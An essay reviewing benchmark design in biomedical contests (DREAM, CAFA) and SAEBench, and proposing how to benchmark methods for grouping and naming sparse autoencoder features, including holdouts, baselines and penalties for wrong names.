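*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) reports on one of the DREAM series of open biomedical data competitions, in which more than 400 participants looked for modules in six human gene and protein networks. One network came from co-expression in 19,019 tissue samples, two came from protein interactions, and one each came from signalling, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and shared evolutionary history.

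The organisers replaced every gene name with a random number. They also used versions of the networks that were not yet public, because participants could otherwise have identified the genes by aligning a network with its published version. Participants therefore could not use existing biological knowledge about a gene to place it in a module.

The organisers scored the modules using 180 genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find genetic variants linked to a disease or trait. None of the networks was built from this kind of data. A module counted as trait-associated if its genes had stronger links to at least one trait than the other genes in the network did, at a false discovery rate of 5%. A method's score was its number of trait-associated modules across the six networks.

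Two precautions made this score harder to inflate. Before testing a module, the scoring software merged neighbouring genes that are often inherited together, because one variant can make several of them look important. Teams that submitted more modules also faced a stricter correction for multiple testing.

The organisers used 76 of the studies for a public leaderboard and kept 104 for the final ranking. They put studies of closely related traits, such as height and male height, on the same side of the split. In the single-network contest, each team could make at most 25 leaderboard submissions before its one final submission.

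Of the 42 single-network methods, the top five scored between 55 and 60, and no other scored above 50. The five came from four different families of algorithm, so no general approach clearly won. To check how much the ranking depended on the choice of traits, the organisers rescored the methods on 1,000 random subsets of the final studies. They then compared each method with the winner:

K = (subsets in which the winner scored higher) / (subsets in which the other method scored at least as high)

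They treated a K below 3 as a tie. For example, if the winner scores higher in 700 subsets and the other method does at least as well in 300, K is 700/300, or about 2.3, so the methods tie.

The results suggest that groups should not be judged by their internal structure alone. Modularity, a popular measure of cluster quality, is the share of a network's links that fall inside modules, minus the share expected in a random network with the same node degrees. Its correlation with the challenge score was only 0.45. Neither the number of modules nor their average size, which ranged from 7 to 66 genes, predicted the score.

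The methods also differed in which trait-associated modules they found. Within a given network, only 46% of these modules were found by more than one method. Most of the others were probably not chance findings, because the false discovery rate was limited, so a researcher who relies on one method will probably miss many real associations.

Another 33 entries could combine information from all six networks. Three scored slightly higher than the best single-network method, but the difference was not significant, so the organisers declared no winner. The best of the three had simply merged the two protein interaction networks.

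Under this scoring, a module for a real process receives no credit if none of the 180 studies covers a related trait. The rules also allowed each gene only one module, although many genes have several functions. A method could also score well by making safe guesses, since modules with generic functions can earn credit. When the organisers combined the entries into consensus modules for one protein interaction network, about a third of the trait-associated modules had generic functions.

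Reusing a benchmark can also weaken it. Gézsi and Antal (2024), in *GNN4DM*, adopt the DREAM scoring, but their method also takes results from genome-wide association studies as input. They gave it 3,545 sets of results from outside UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept 1,211 sets from UK Biobank for evaluation. The two groups come from different studies but could include the same traits, such as height. The method may still be good, but its score no longer measures how much a network alone can reveal about disease.

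### Predictions made before the answers arrive

The Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation (CAFA) tests predicted GO terms rather than modules. The organisers publish a list of proteins, collect predictions, and then wait for curators to add new experimental annotations. In the first round, participants made predictions for about 47,000 proteins, and six months later about 750 of these had new annotations.

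Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Characterizing the state of the art*, re-analysed the entries of 16 of the 56 algorithms, along with two standard methods based on protein sequences. One of these was BLAST, which finds proteins with similar sequences so that their annotations can be copied. As a null, they gave every protein the same list of GO terms, ranked by how common each term is. The table shows the results for biological processes.

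| Method | Score under the published rules | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 18 methods | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| BLAST | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| All 18 methods combined | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Same list for every protein | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Under the published rules, only three of the 18 methods beat the null, because the rules gave credit for broad terms and scored each protein separately. For example, "molecular function" is the top term of its branch of GO, so it is correct for every protein in that part of the contest. A method that predicted nothing else would have scored 0.19, because it would never be wrong and a typical protein had only about seven correct terms. The AUC instead compares different proteins for the same term, so a list that is the same for every protein scores exactly 0.5. By this measure, BLAST was the best single method.

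Waiting for new annotations also did not guarantee that the answers were new. Many of the proteins already had provisional annotations that computers had assigned based on sequence similarity. For human and mouse proteins, submitting these old annotations unchanged would have tied with the best algorithm on the number of informative predictions. Gillis and Pavlidis also found that the evidence for all ten of the most informative correct predictions was public before the contest began, and in one case it dated from 1982.

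Pavlidis and colleagues compare the successful methods to a stage mentalist, who can guess common names and illnesses or look up the audience in advance. They argue that the contest tested how well methods could predict which proteins curators would annotate, and with which terms, more than how well they could predict what genes do. This criticism of the first round is fair, although the re-analysis covered only some of the entries.

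The organisers also changed the rules after the contest, excluding the very common term "protein binding" from the main evaluation. Had they kept that term, the null would have been among the top performers. There are good reasons to exclude such an uninformative term, but a change made after the results were known is hard to trust. Pavlidis and colleagues point out that organisers depend on willing participants and so have a reason not to embarrass them.

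Later rounds dealt with several of these problems. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods*, the report on the second round, uses BLAST and term frequency as standard baselines and finds that the top methods had improved. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) covers the third round and describes experiments carried out partly for the contest. Researchers screened mutants across the whole genomes of a fungus and a bacterium, and tested selected fruit fly genes for a role in long-term memory. A whole-genome screen tests all the genes it can reach, not just those that curators choose. The best methods clearly beat the baselines in the fungus and the fly, but left much room for improvement.

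The fourth round compared 148 methods after a five-year wait. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports clear progress since the second round. But methods did worse, and their rankings were less stable, on proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more of the same type. The fifth round ran on Kaggle, a platform for data competitions, and drew 1,625 teams, according to *Whole-proteome structure/function prediction in uropathogenic E. coli*. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) found higher accuracy than in any earlier round. It also tested the methods on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which addresses the problem of old answers. A sixth round opened in October 2025.

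*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that keeps testing methods between rounds. Each method runs offline as a self-contained software package, so it cannot look up new annotations. The server repeats the evaluation with each release of new annotations, roughly every eight weeks, and its baselines include the provisional annotations that did so well in the first round. As in any contest of this type, a correct prediction still counts as wrong until somebody does the experiment and a curator records the result.

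### Known regulators as the answer key

*A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data* (Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys, 2018) compared 42 methods on nine data sets from bacteria, yeast, humans and simulations. It used existing records of which regulators control which genes to define known modules in three ways: genes that share at least one regulator, genes with exactly the same regulators, and genes that are densely linked in the regulatory network. Each method's score was its improvement over the score for randomly permuted versions of the known modules.

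Each method was tuned on one data set and tested on another to prevent overfitting. The best methods used independent component analysis, which describes the expression table as a sum of a few underlying patterns and lets a gene belong to several modules. These methods lost their advantage when samples were few.

WGCNA was among the better clustering methods in Saelens and colleagues' comparison but was not competitive in the DREAM challenge. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Saelens and colleagues gave the methods expression tables and looked for shared regulators, while the DREAM organisers gave participants finished networks and looked for disease genes. Rankings of methods for grouping neural network features will probably also depend on what the groups are for.

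On human data, the methods generally did no better than random when scored against the human regulatory network. Saelens and colleagues blamed false links in that network and switched to a different score. Their explanation is plausible, since many of the same methods worked on bacteria and yeast. But without a reliable reference network, they could not rule out that the methods work less well on human data.

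### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, present a benchmark for sparse autoencoders and apply it to more than 200 of them. It has eight metrics, which cover four abilities:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Does the language model still predict text well when its activity is replaced by the autoencoder's approximation? |
| Interpretability | How well do the features' automatic labels do in detection scoring? |
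| Concept detection | Can a single feature identify a known concept, such as positive sentiment? |
| Separation of concepts | Can an intervention make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there? |

One of the benchmark's metrics for separating concepts comes close to testing groups of features. For each class of text, the benchmark trains a simple classifier and finds the features most relevant to that class. It then ablates a set of them, usually 20, and measures how much each classifier's performance drops. The score is high if ablating the features for one class lowers the performance of only that class's classifier.

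However, in the benchmark, these features are selected using the known classes. Researchers cannot submit named groups for scoring, so none of the eight metrics evaluates a grouping method or a group's label, though newer benchmarks may.

The results still matter for grouping. Autoencoders with the "Matryoshka" design, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts separate. Reconstruction, which researchers usually optimise, was thus a poor guide to other qualities, as modularity was in the DREAM challenge. Larger dictionaries also tended to have more accurate labels, but most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a fixed number of features as the dictionary grew. Individual features can therefore have good labels even when a concept is scattered across many of them, which is the problem that grouping is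 meant to address.

A benchmark needs more than one model, because the Matryoshka design's advantage in removing unwanted correlations appeared in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their concept tests cover only concepts with reliable labelled data, and that any single overall score would depend on arbitrary weightings.

### Hiding the features' identities

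These benchmarks suggest a design for benchmarking feature grouping and naming, although nobody has shown that combining them works. The organisers would train new autoencoders on several models and run them on private text. In a grouping contest, participants would receive the activations with the features and tokens in random order, and return groups that could overlap or leave features out. In a separate naming contest, they would receive groups with example passages and return names.

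Hiding the features' identities would show which grouping methods rely on existing automatic labels. Some methods also need the features' directions, so the organisers could apply the same random rotation to all the directions. This preserves every cosine similarity but makes the directions hard to match with a public dictionary.

A participant could still try to identify features by comparing their activation densities with those in a public dictionary. Training the autoencoders from a new random seed would make this harder, because many features do not reappear. Keeping the text private would also prevent participants from matching features by the tokens that activate them.

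Training new autoencoders is practical for small models. Anonymity has a bigger drawback, which is that it excludes some legitimate methods, such as those that calculate which words a feature promotes. The naming contest cannot be anonymous in the same way because a name has to describe the text, so the organisers could instead use documents written after the participants' language models finished training.

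### Testing groups with a different kind of evidence

The DREAM organisers could test every method against genome-wide association studies because none of the networks were built from those studies. For neural network features, the right test depends on how the method formed the groups.

| Basis of the groups | Suitable test | Partly circular test |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Whether ablating each member has similar effects | Co-activation on similar text |
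| Direction | Co-activation within domains on new text | Similarity of effects, since similar directions push the model similarly |
| Automatic labels | Whether ablating each member has similar effects | Whether the labels resemble one another |

The benchmark should run both the ablation test and the co-activation test on every entry and report the results separately. A method that groups features by direction should do well on ablation, so its co-activation result is more informative. The new text should also have a different mix of domains. Otherwise, groups that depend on the composition effect may pass again.

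For the ablation test, the organisers would ablate each feature on passages where it is active and record how the model's predictions change. They would then check whether these changes are more similar within a group than within matched random sets of features. The test should reveal groups whose features share a topic but affect predictions differently.

Participants could inflate their scores with near-duplicate features, which have nearly the same effects. If the score is the number of groups that pass, they could also split eleven "San Francisco" features into three groups and get credit three times. The organisers should merge near-duplicates before scoring, as the DREAM software merged neighbouring genes, and count groups with nearly the same effects only once.

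Ablation needs more computation than any other part of the design. Testing 16,384 features on 50 passages each takes about 820,000 runs of the model, which is practical for a small model. A dictionary of 34 million features would take 1.7 billion runs. With large dictionaries, the organisers could test a random sample of groups and up to ten members of each, without telling participants which ones.

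### Keeping part of the test sealed

A sealed holdout protects against methods that teams have tuned to the leaderboard. As with ablations, picking the best of many results exaggerates how good that result is. If 25 equally good submissions had scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically score about 4 points too high. The top five DREAM methods were only 5 points apart.

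The organisers should keep related material together, either on the leaderboard or in the holdout. If contracts are on the leaderboard and court rulings are in the holdout, a method tuned to legal text will have an advantage on both. The organisers should also hold out at least one whole model, since results can differ between models.

A team could get around the limit on submissions by entering under several names. Its software could also send back data about the holdout, so the organisers should run every entry offline, as LAFA does. Even then, each published ranking reveals something about the holdout, so the organisers will need a new holdout after a few rounds.

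Testing predictions against new evidence is much faster for features than for genes. The CAFA organisers had to wait months or years for curators to add annotations, while researchers can run a model on new text or perform new ablations within days. They can also test every submitted name directly, so a correct name doesn't have to count as wrong just because nobody has checked it.

### Baselines that should lose

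The organisers should publish the baselines and the scoring code before the contest, so that they cannot later drop an unfavourable comparison without anyone noticing. In the naming contest, one baseline should give every group the same common name, such as "punctuation", and another should combine the automatic labels of each group's members. In the grouping contest, the baselines should include matched random groups, groups from an untrained model, and a standard clustering algorithm with its default settings.

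A benchmark also needs enough random groupings. The 17 in the DREAM challenge were enough to estimate an average, but a method that beat all of them would still have a p-value of at least 0.056.

If a common name scores well, the organisers can give more credit for specific ones. One way is to measure the information in a name as

I = −log₂ p

where p is the share of all features that the name fits. If "English text" fits 60% of features, it is worth 0.7 bits. If "copyright disputes" fits 0.1%, it is worth about 10.

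This rule would encourage participants to choose names that are too narrow. The benchmark should therefore give a name credit for its bits only if the name fits most of the group and passes detection scoring against near misses. These baselines take little compute, but checking how many features each name fits requires many language model calls. A random sample of the dictionary is accurate enough for names that fit many features, but names that fit few need a larger sample.

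### Credit for leaving a group unnamed

If the naming contest counts only correct names, participants have nothing to lose by naming every group. The organisers should mix in groups with no common theme and subtract points for wrong names. If a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name costs c points and no name earns 0, it pays to give a name only when the probability that it is correct is above

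c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the participant should be more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, more than 75%. The table shows three invented participants who receive 60 real groups and 40 random ones.

| Participant | Correct names | Wrong names | Score with no penalty | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names every group | 45 | 55 | 45 | −10 | −120 |
| Names only clear cases | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
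| Names nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the first participant wins despite naming all 40 random groups. Any penalty above about 0.11 points puts the cautious participant ahead. Since c affects the ranking, the organisers should announce its value in advance and report results for other values too.

Participants could learn to recognise the random groups by their mix of unrelated text instead of judging whether the members share a meaning. Some of the false groups should therefore come from a single type of text, like the outsiders in the earlier naming test. These groups are easy to assemble, but a person has to check a sample of them because some may share a theme by accident.

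A similar rule could apply to grouping. DREAM participants did not have to assign every gene to a group, which is sensible for features too, but benchmark organisers should report how much of the dictionary each method covers.

### Planting a known answer

All these tests evaluate groups indirectly, because nobody knows the correct groups in a real language model. In simulated activations, the organisers can decide which features belong together. They could plant 20 groups whose members share a cause and 20 sets whose members are merely active in the same domain, then add dense features and near-duplicates.

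Suppose a method returns 35 groups, of which 18 match planted groups exactly and 17 contain features that share only a domain. The method has recovered 90% of the planted groups, but only 51% of the groups it returned are correct. Reporting both numbers shows that the composition effect caused errors. A test on a real model could show that some groups were poor, but it would show the reason less clearly. The organisers could also score the method against the domains, for researchers who want groups that follow topics.

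Simulations cost almost nothing, but participants can tune their methods to the way the organisers generate the data. Unrealistic simulations can also favour the wrong methods. Most earlier comparisons found that biclustering, which looks for genes that are co-expressed in only some samples, beats ordinary clustering. Saelens and colleagues found no such advantage overall, and partly attributed the earlier results to reliance on synthetic data.

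A more realistic option is to train a small language model on invented facts, such as the capitals and currencies of 30 fictional countries. The organisers could check that the model had learned the facts by asking it about each country, but they would not know which features represent a country, or whether the model has separate features for it. Models trained on board games are a compromise, because the rules determine what a good player must keep track of. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that evaluated autoencoders using such models.

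Simulations with planted answers are most useful for eliminating methods, because a method that cannot separate a common cause from a shared domain in a simple simulation is unlikely to do so in a real model. Methods that succeed still have to pass the other tests.
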